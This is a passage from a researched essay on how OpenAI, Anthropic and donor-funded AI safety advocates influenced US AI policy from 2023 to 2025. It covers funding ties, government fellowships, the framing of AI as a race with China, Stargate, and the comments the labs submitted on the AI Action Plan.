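Anthropic's personal ties were closer. Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Daniela Amodei and had once been Dario's roommate. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei had all read a draft of Altman's essay on machine intelligence eight years earlier.

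The links extended into government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, on Muehlhauser's recommendation, for Matheny to spend as he chose. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month of Biden's order, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy's page lists a separate biosecurity gift at $14 million, though Politico reported $10 million. That September, Matheny became one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company.

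Matheny had earlier founded CSET, the Georgetown research center, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then worked in Biden's White House and brought in a colleague from CSET, Ben Buchanan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later defended. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so the donors were not paying for his time at the White House.

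Some people moved between the labs, safety nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher, left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Amodei's testimony named as a developer of tests for systems that might escape control. By early 2024 he was headed to NIST's AI Safety Institute, according to *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile commentary in The Daily Beast. Another OpenAI employee went directly from the company to Congress, as a fellow in Blumenthal's office.

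### The fellowship dispute

That fellow's salary came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping Schumer on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs show two of these fellows inside the closed September forum.

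Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest and thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had a stake. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who attended the September forum, worried that the network would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing and favor licenses that entrenched OpenAI and Anthropic. Brendan Bordelon, who reported the story, told Schreckinger (2023) in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* that the donors' money made skeptics in Washington reluctant to speak on the record. He also said that even critics thought most of these people sincerely believed in the danger.

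Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or choose which offices they joined. He said it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much of its funding still came from that group. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

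Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and called the idea that its funders or grantees were motivated by money "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and help smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic stake into his philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. RAND and CSET both said that donors did not control their conclusions.

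A spokesperson for Blumenthal would not say whether Blumenthal's fellow was working on the licensing plan the senator had published with Hawley, and said the senator made his own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The reporting is strong evidence that donors funded people close to the decisions, but it does not identify a clause or a vote that a fellow changed.

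Groups outside the movement also paid for government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounted that a charity founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to other programs that fund technology fellows in Congress. Both supporters and critics of the network attributed much of its influence to Congress's shortage of technical staff.

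### One channel or two?

RAND's ties make a good case for treating the labs and the advocates as a single channel. Its chief executive was an Anthropic trustee, its AI work received money from an early Anthropic investor's foundation, and its staff drafted parts of the president's order. An official who heard about biological risk from Amodei, Matheny and a Horizon fellow might have counted three independent sources, though they shared donors, friends and arguments. Mitt Romney said that testimony from witnesses including Alstott, a researcher at RAND rather than at a lab, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

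Licensing is another example. On April 19, 2023, almost a month before Altman proposed licenses to the Senate, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to contacts outside RAND and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND said this was because the plan was not final. Altman had suggested a regulator in 2015, so he did not need Alstott for the idea, but some of the staff who prepared senators for his hearing may already have read a version of Alstott's plan.

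One reason to think that labs and safety advocates reached government through two separate channels is that the lab leaders' companies were enough to get them meetings. The White House invited Amodei and Altman in May 2023 because they ran leading AI companies, and Blumenthal introduced Anthropic as a leading AI company. By October, Amazon planned to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft had already put billions into OpenAI, far more than donors worried about AI risk had given either company. Senators would very likely have met with the chief executives of such companies even if Horizon had never existed.

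People with these ties also disagreed on major issues. Matheny and Alstott wanted licensing, while Clark opposed it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, removed Altman, who returned within days. Cruz's letter called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but the money had gone from the donors to the labs.

If advocates had stayed out of Washington in 2023, Altman and Amodei would almost certainly still have testified, and Anthropic could still have run its biology study and briefed officials on it. The reporting rules in Biden's order might have been quite different without RAND's drafts. If the movement had never existed, the change would have been much greater for Anthropic, which took early money from Moskovitz and had one of his foundation's officers on its board. OpenAI would have lost a $30 million grant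 and some of the ideas its founders started with, but it would probably still have had ChatGPT to show Congress.

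## 2024 to January 2025: The labs present AI as a contest with China

In 2023 Altman and Amodei had told governments mainly about dangers that every country shared, and Altman had invited China to help write the safety rules. Over the next year or so, both put more weight on the idea that whoever led in AI would gain power over everyone else. The idea wasn't new to either of them, since Altman had reportedly raised it with intelligence officials in 2017 and Amodei had asked the Senate to keep advanced chips from adversaries. But Altman's requests changed along with his emphasis, from licenses in May 2023 to data centers and power plants by late 2024.

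A former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission and President Biden's national security staff also described AI as a contest with China in these months, so it is hard to say how much of the change in Washington came from the labs.

### OpenAI drops its ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new version still barred customers from harming people and from developing or using weapons, but it dropped the general ban on military work.

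Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added that it wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons themselves.

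Felix gave neither AGI nor China as a reason. The Intercept found signs that service members were already using ChatGPT for paperwork, and the agency that analyzes satellite imagery for the military had speculated about using it to help its analysts. The change looks more like a response to potential customers than part of an argument about the stakes of AGI, but it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to care how the government saw national security. In June, the company appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board.

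### "Situational Awareness"

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the most detailed case for a race with China. He published it in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him for what it said was leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, and that the real reason for his firing was a memo warning that foreign agents could steal OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI denied that it had fired him over his security concerns.

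Aschenbrenner argued that AI had improved steadily as developers used more computing power, and that if the trend continued, AGI was plausible by 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would follow soon after, and a lead of a few months could then decide a war. He said the labs guarded their models so poorly that China could copy them. In "IV. The Project," the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, he concluded that no startup could handle superintelligence and predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Congress would spend trillions, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a coalition of democracies would form. He didn't think the government would need to nationalize the labs, since it might deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing.

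Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive. He expected the government to step in whether or not anyone wanted it to. He cited early 2020, when officials went from dismissing Covid to spending trillions of dollars within weeks, and the development of the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale program did not begin until December 1941. If Aschenbrenner is right that governments act only when the evidence becomes overwhelming, no single messenger, including him, matters very much.

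*Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 critique from within the safety community, called the essay's narrative "performative" rather than merely descriptive, arguing that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's AGI timeline depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

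The essay is hard to assign to either the labs or the advocates. According to a profile in Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner co-founded the effective altruism chapter at Columbia University and worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that financed work on AI risk until its founder's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. One of his few colleagues there, Avital Balwit, later became Amodei's chief of staff and Aschenbrenner's fiancée. At OpenAI he joined the team working on how to control AI smarter than people. An AI governance expert told the magazine that he had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. A former colleague remembered him presenting some of the essay's themes at a company-wide meeting.

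Many safety researchers felt that he had betrayed them by turning their warnings into a pitch to investors. He launched a hedge fund alongside the essay, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund nearly collapsed in July 2026.

Policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, according to Fortune. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, expected that "some general or national security person" would read it and conclude that it required action. Fortune names no official who changed a policy because of it. The essay would not have helped the labs much with the readers it persuaded, because Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs' security was abysmal and that no "random CEO" should command superintelligence.

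### Altman's "democratic vision" for AI

Seven weeks after the essay appeared, Altman made his own public case in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would, and that there was "no third option". He warned that if authoritarians took the lead, they would force companies to hand over users' data and would build new cyberweapons. As evidence of their intentions, he cited two examples from 2017, neither of them about AGI: China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world.

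He made four requests, which Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, summarized:

1. Companies and the government should protect models and training data from theft.
2. The country should build far more data centers and power plants.
3. The government should settle its rules on exporting AI technology and on foreign investment in it.
4. Countries should find new ways to agree on norms for AI, with particular attention to safety.

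In the article, Altman compared AI to electricity and the internet and did not mention AGI, human extinction or licenses. An official who read it would have learned that leadership in AI mattered a great deal, but not that AI might soon match people at most intellectual work. In this case, the argument about a race with China replaced the claim about AGI rather than bringing it to a wider audience.

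He kept some of his message from 2023. He still wanted an "ongoing dialogue" with China, and he mentioned his proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but now as only one possible model. Another was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of addresses. This was a much weaker idea because ICANN, unlike the atomic agency, doesn't carry out inspections.

In an interview about the article, Altman told Axios (2024) that he was grateful for what Washington was doing but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He also wanted state governments to do more to provide data centers, power, water and manufacturing, and promised to work with whoever won November's presidential election.

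Some safety advocates were scathing. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) said that his agenda came down to the government giving him more money, and that it contained no concrete safety proposals. The second charge is a little unfair, because Altman proposed protecting powerful models from theft, which is a safety measure, and linking the AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up. But none of the proposals in his article would have required OpenAI to pass a test before releasing a model, as his proposals to the Senate would have.

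### The White House meeting on data centers

On September 12, 2024, Altman and Amodei joined ten other industry representatives at the White House to discuss power and permits for AI data centers. The others included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and senior people from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and several electricity companies. The White House's *Readout of White House Roundtable on U.S. Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2024) lists 18 officials, including Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan, but nobody from a safety group. Altman and Amodei had independent access here because their companies were large users of electricity.

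The same day, the administration announced a task force on data centers, led by its economic and national security staff. It also promised faster permitting and a team at the Energy Department to help developers find loans, grants and power. Officials must have prepared most of this beforehand, so the meeting can have had little effect on it, though the companies may have asked for these measures earlier. The official summary refers several times to national security and American leadership, but mentions neither China nor AGI.

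After the meeting, OpenAI gave officials a document on the economic and security benefits of data centers that would each draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI presented them as necessary for building more advanced models and competing with China, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024).

OpenAI later attached its analysis to a letter to a federal agency. It estimated that one such center would hold two million AI chips and cover 30 million square feet, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. Amazon's cloud business, one of the largest in the world, had recently reported 38.2 million square feet in total. In 2018, Brockman had told Congress that growth in computing power might lead to AGI and had asked the government to measure that growth, but OpenAI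 was now asking the government to help build computing capacity.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do in fields such as medicine. In a section on peace and government, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy, since it would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He concluded that democracies needed to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

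His "current guess" at the best method was an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer.

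Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei had now all called for a coalition of democracies within five months, though they wanted different things from it:

| | Aschenbrenner, June | Altman, July | Amodei, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the coalition must win | Superintelligence | Leadership in AI | A clear lead in powerful AI |
| Who builds the technology | A government project that absorbs the labs | Private companies, with government help | Companies working closely with democratic governments |
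| Military purpose | To replace the entire existing American arsenal | Mainly defense against hackers and spies | "Robust military superiority" |
| Treatment of rivals | Beat them, then enforce limits on who has superintelligence | Keep talking to China about norms | Isolate them, then offer them a share of the benefits |

Amodei wrote in a footnote that the strategy's name was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper, which set out roughly the same plan. RAND had close ties to both Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, so Anthropic's message on this point was not independent of the advocates' network. The plan was also not entirely new to the government, which had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China two years earlier.

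Other advocates were appalled by Amodei's plan. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quoted it at length and called it a "suicide race". He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that everyone loses a race to AGI if anyone gets there, because nobody knows how to control such a system. He wanted countries to ban AGI until its developers could prove it was controllable, and to keep developing "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for specific tasks. He thought China and the United States would each have reason to adopt such rules for their own safety, as they do for drugs and aircraft.

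Much of this disagreement is about whether a lead would make AI safer. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a lead over China would leave room for strict tests, and Aschenbrenner wrote of spending "some of our lead" on safety work. If the coalition is two years ahead and needs one year to make its AI controllable, it can pause for that year and still finish first. But it can't if its haste provokes China into a crash program that cuts the lead to six months. The plan also requires that the leader be willing to stop and that someone be able to tell when a system is safe. Tegmark doubted that the safety problem could be solved in anything close to the time available.

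Tegmark also observed that the strategy was gaining support in the "AI safety" community and among people in technology and security. By late 2024, safety advocates did not have a single message for governments about China. One could have told an official that the United States must reach AGI first, while another could have said that it must not build AGI at all.

### Biden's National Security Memorandum

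Biden issued his National Security Memorandum on AI the same month. In it, he told defense and intelligence agencies to make more use of the most advanced models and to help protect American AI developers from foreign spies. He also made the government's AI Safety Institute the companies' main point of contact for safety testing.

This policy predates the essays and articles of 2024. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already called for the memorandum, and Sullivan, whose staff helped lead its preparation, had been considering the subject since at least 2022. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes the planning exercise he began that year. Officials from several agencies worked in the White House Situation Room, considering how an AI arms race between the United States and China might unfold, "from trade wars to real wars", and possibly even the arrival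 of AGI. Sullivan's staff had therefore connected AGI with China at least a year and a half before Altman's article in the Washington Post.

RAND's staff had contributed most to section 4 of the order, which contains the requirement for a memorandum, although it is not publicly known whether they suggested that clause. Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, had come from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. He and Sullivan had met Altman and Amodei six weeks before Biden signed the order. Still, the dates make it very unlikely that the White House got the idea from the labs' public turn to the China race argument.

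### A commission asks for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had such a project.

The commission's 793-page report describes at length how China hoped to build an AI industry that could withstand American restrictions. It mentions AGI only a few times, each time to recommend that the United States build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report contains no evidence for this claim, though it may still have been true.

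Critics also found basic mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model rather than a company. In a single sentence, it defines AGI both as AI that is as good as people or better and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the report before the commission proposed a program on the scale of the atomic bomb project. They don't show that the recommendation was wrong, and a defender could reply that AGI would matter enormously even if the commissioners were vague about the details.

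The idea seems to have come from Silicon Valley, where people had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it to a wide audience, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). He had predicted that officials would begin asking in about 2026 or 2027 whether they needed one, but the commission recommended it five months after he published. The timing is consistent with his essay having influenced the commission, but does not prove it. OpenAI was using similar Cold War language. A week before the commission's report came out, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the country faced a "compute gap", echoing the "missile gap", which had turned out not to exist.

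At least one prominent safety advocate opposed the idea. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued, with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, that if the United States tried to build a superweapon, rivals would sabotage the project or escalate (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). By then, Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, was already saying that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project".

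### Altman tells Trump that AGI is coming

Trump's election could have shut Altman out of the White House. Altman had donated to Democrats for years and criticized Trump during his first term. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had become one of Trump's closest allies. Altman's earlier request for licenses would not have helped either, because Vice President-elect JD Vance suspected that big AI companies wanted regulation to keep out smaller ones.

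Altman talked about China and building AI infrastructure. The day after the election, he posted that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in AI "with democratic values". Weeks later, he told Fox Business that the country needed the best AI infrastructure in the world and that Trump would be "very good at that", according to *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024).

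Altman and Trump spoke by phone on January 17, 2025, three days before the inauguration. *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, a New York Times report by Kang and Metz, gives the fullest account of the call. Three people familiar with it told the reporters that it lasted 25 minutes and that Altman said the technology industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration. They said he also told Trump that, to get there before Chinese competitors, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers across the country.

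On January 21, the day after the inauguration, Altman stood behind Trump at the White House as the president announced the deal, called Stargate. Trump described it as the "largest AI infrastructure project by far in history". The partners, who hoped eventually to invest $500 billion, had been working on it for months and timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President," Altman told him. When Musk publicly criticized the plan, Trump replied, "He hates one of the people", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*.

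No safety advocate seems to have helped Altman reach Trump. Kang and Metz report that he relied on Doug Burgum, whom Trump had chosen as interior secretary, and on the heads of his two partner companies, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. The call is therefore the clearest known case of a lab leader telling a head of government that AGI was near without the advocates' help. The account depends on unnamed sources, but three of them agreed on the central claim, which also matches what Altman was saying in public.

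Altman's sincerity is harder to judge from the call alone. He might have said this because he expected AGI within four years, or only because he wanted the incoming president's support for a very large construction project.

Altman's other statements are some evidence that he believed the forecast. He had made it in an interview published before the call, as Keegan (2025) reported in *Altman* on January 6. In September 2025, with Stargate well under way, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries beyond human ability within a couple of years, and that he would be willing to call such AI superintelligence. He had also been writing about superhuman AI since before OpenAI existed, when he had no data centers to promote.

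But investors also hear a chief executive's public forecasts, so consistency is only modest evidence of sincerity. Keegan also noted that Altman admitted to changing what he meant by AGI, and a looser definition makes the prediction more likely to come true. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on January 20, three days after the call, Altman complained that online "hype" about his company was out of control. He was denying a rumor that OpenAI had already built AGI, which didn't contradict what he had told Trump, but he was trying to lower the public's expectations in the same week that he raised the president's.

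The size of the investment doesn't prove that Altman believed AGI was near, either. In September 2025, at Stargate's main site, an 800-acre complex under construction in Abilene, Texas, he said that everything OpenAI was building "won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). If so, OpenAI had good reason to build the data centers even if AGI was decades away. Altman probably believed that AGI was near, but he told Trump so when it was most useful to OpenAI.

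It is less clear that he convinced Trump. A person familiar with the call said that Trump was particularly animated about building AI in the United States rather than China, and about what that could mean for jobs, according to CNBC's *Trump had phone call with OpenAI's Sam Altman last week* (2025). Trump could have cared about both without believing the claims about AGI.

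## March to July 2025: The AI Action Plan submissions

Three days after his inauguration, Trump signed an executive order that called for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain and, according to the White House, received more than 10,000 comments by the March 15, 2025 deadline. Because anyone could comment, the submissions are better evidence of what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for, and what effect it had, than of their access to government. Both labs and several safety groups answered the same question within about a week of each other, and their requests can be compared with the plan the White House published in July.

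### Two forecasts and two lists of requests

Anthropic (2025) submitted ten pages on March 6. It defined powerful AI as systems with Nobel-level intellect that can work alone for days or weeks, use any software a person can use, and control laboratory equipment and robots. It wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction it was more confident, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

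Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's 15-page submission on March 13. OpenAI wrote that American companies were approaching AGI but gave no date, although Altman had told Trump in January that it would arrive during his term. Instead, the company described three trends. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Computers once took 20 years to beat people at a new test and now take one or two.

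Under the first trend, intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources used, so each equal gain requires multiplying those resources by the same number. If one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, a company that spent $100 million on a model must spend $1 billion for the next step and $10 billion for the one after. That is profitable only if each step is worth far more than the last. OpenAI said it believed this, calling the value of rising intelligence "super-exponential", but offered no evidence.

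| | Anthropic, March 6 | OpenAI, March 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | AGI is approaching; no date |
| China | A rival that must not get advanced chips or steal models | A ruling party "determined to overtake us by 2030", with the American lead narrowing |
| Rules for labs | Government testing, mandatory if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary cooperation, with protection from state laws |
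| Chip exports | Control the H20 chip; lower a 1,700-chip exemption; demand anti-smuggling agreements | Keep three tiers of countries, but put more of them in the top tier and end country caps |
| Copyright | No request | Freedom to train on copyrighted work |
| Infrastructure | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, new transmission lines, tax credits, loans and guarantees |
| Government use | AI help wherever federal employees handle text, images, audio or video | Faster security approval; custom models for national security |
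| Treatment of risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of models, economic upheaval | Dangers of Chinese models; weapons and cyber risks, as subjects for voluntary cooperation |

Nvidia had introduced the H20 chip in 2024 for sale to China, and American export controls did not cover it. Anthropic argued that the chip was poor at initial training but excellent at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts. The 1,700-chip exemption was part of the "diffusion rule", issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. A smuggler could therefore collect 48,000 chips by having thirty front companies order 1,600 each.

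Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned human extinction or asked for licenses to build AI. In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that every new model should have to pass safety tests, but Anthropic now wrote that the government should first build the capacity to determine whether such a requirement was necessary. Anthropic did warn officials that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in helping with biological weapons. It also warned that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic's only request about losing control of AI was for a study of security for "highly agentic models". OpenAI presented AGI almost entirely as a source of freedom and prosperity.

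Both companies wrote to an administration that had just revoked Biden's order on AI, so their tone may reflect their readers as much as their beliefs.

### Does competition with China support OpenAI's requests?

Lehane listed four strategic advantages for China. Two were the state's power to marshal resources and its Belt and Road program of building infrastructure abroad. The other two came from AI laws in American states and copyright rules in democracies, both of which OpenAI wanted changed.

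OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, and argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. If so, competition with China is a reason to replace state laws with a single federal standard, but a binding standard would do that as well as a voluntary one. OpenAI named California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, as the kind of law it wanted to override. The bill would have required developers to protect their most powerful models from theft, and OpenAI's own warning about Chinese economic espionage is a reason for stricter security rules.

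Anthropic also saw AI as a competition between the United States and China, but it asked Washington to tighten the export rule that OpenAI wanted to loosen. The right policy depends largely on what the two countries are competing for. If the aim is to build AGI first, chips that leak to China could be very damaging, and the government should watch the middle tier of countries closely. Refusing sales to those countries sends customers to Huawei, however, which is a problem if the aim is to have the world use American AI. OpenAI mentioned AGI in its opening paragraph, but its case on exports was mainly about market share, and it used the business term "total addressable market". It did want China itself to remain cut off, and it wanted stronger controls for countries that had let chips leak.

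OpenAI's boldest argument about China concerned copyright. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones lose the protection of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. OpenAI reasonably pointed out that limiting American companies would not stop Chinese ones from copying the same books. But this doesn't show that access should be free, because Congress could let companies train on any work in return for a fee. OpenAI also didn't explain why this disadvantage would outweigh American leads in chips and capital.

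OpenAI's case for infrastructure was stronger. If computing power largely determines who leads, and China can build power plants faster, the United States has good reason to speed up its permits. Anthropic agreed, and expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. But OpenAI also wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were already waiting to be invested, which weakens its case for loans, tax credits and government guarantees.

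OpenAI complained that security approval for AI used by the federal government took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, and that there was no clear evidence the longer process protected data better. It suggested temporary waivers and a fast track for American companies whose own models ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would easily have qualified for the fast track. When a rival has skilled hackers, the government has reason to check new tools carefully as well as to adopt useful ones quickly.

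In 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned Congress against an arms race toward AGI and recommended international coordination. In 2025, OpenAI proposed an AI compact among American allies to compete with China's. It did not ask for international coordination, although its premise could also have led to that request.

### Was China pursuing AGI?

In a single sentence, OpenAI mentioned both America's approach to AGI and the Chinese Communist Party's determination to overtake the United States by 2030. Readers could easily connect the two, but OpenAI never wrote that China was racing to build AGI. The 2030 date matches the target in China's 2017 AI plan, which barely mentioned AGI.

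Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke made the best case that there was no such race, writing in The Wire China in September 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Their most telling evidence is that when Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, which would have been a natural time for a crash program, the government instead put more effort into getting businesses to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accused American companies of using the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation, and quoted OpenAI's submission as an example.

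The strongest opposing case is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the same autumn. It notes that the city of Beijing and two national ministries had backed an institute for general AI since 2020 to build agents with humans' core cognitive abilities. The city adopted measures in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai began its own program in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. The paper argues that widespread use of AI pays for frontier research and makes it politically popular, so a government that promotes widespread use may well want frontier research too. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* goes further, calling AGI a goal that the national government shares with DeepSeek and other companies.

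The evidence for the local programs is good, but the claims about national leaders rest largely on inference. The Jamestown Foundation treats Xi's 2018 speech as a blueprint for AGI but acknowledges that he did not use the term in it. It also reads AGI into documents about "new-generation" AI and general-purpose models, which a government might want for ordinary industrial reasons.

In March 2026, China's new five-year plan promised to "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, though the 2017 plan's list of research topics makes that debatable. Trivium thought the cautious verb "explore" showed that Beijing was not yet convinced that ever-larger models were the only route to AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in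 the 15th Five-Year Plan* judged that the government was still more interested in near-term applications than in AGI.

Chinese companies were less cautious. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reported that Liang appeared to be chasing an ultimate goal in AI rather than short-term gains, based on a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*, reported that the company was prioritizing AGI research over products. That September, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that the lab Moonshot had the same goal. He described himself as an outlier for taking Chinese firms' ambitions so seriously. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Liang and Alibaba's chief executive as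 exceptions in an industry that competes more on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

Experts still disagreed about whether China's government wanted AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi saw AI as something to add to many industries, and that China's leaders did not judge each advance by whether it brought AGI closer. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also described officials as intent on spreading AI at home in ways they could monitor and steer. But a November article in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article may express only the journal's view, and it is consistent with a government that is worried about AGI as well as one that wants it.

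In March 2025, the public evidence showed a Chinese government that wanted to lead in AI, some city programs on AGI and at least one ambitious company. It did not show a national crash program, and still doesn't, though a secret one is possible. OpenAI could fairly answer that this matters less than it seems, because a private Chinese company, like an American one, might reach AGI without a state plan.

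### What the safety groups asked for

Two groups that work on severe risks from AI sent comments on March 14. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, submitted *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). The other comment came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group.

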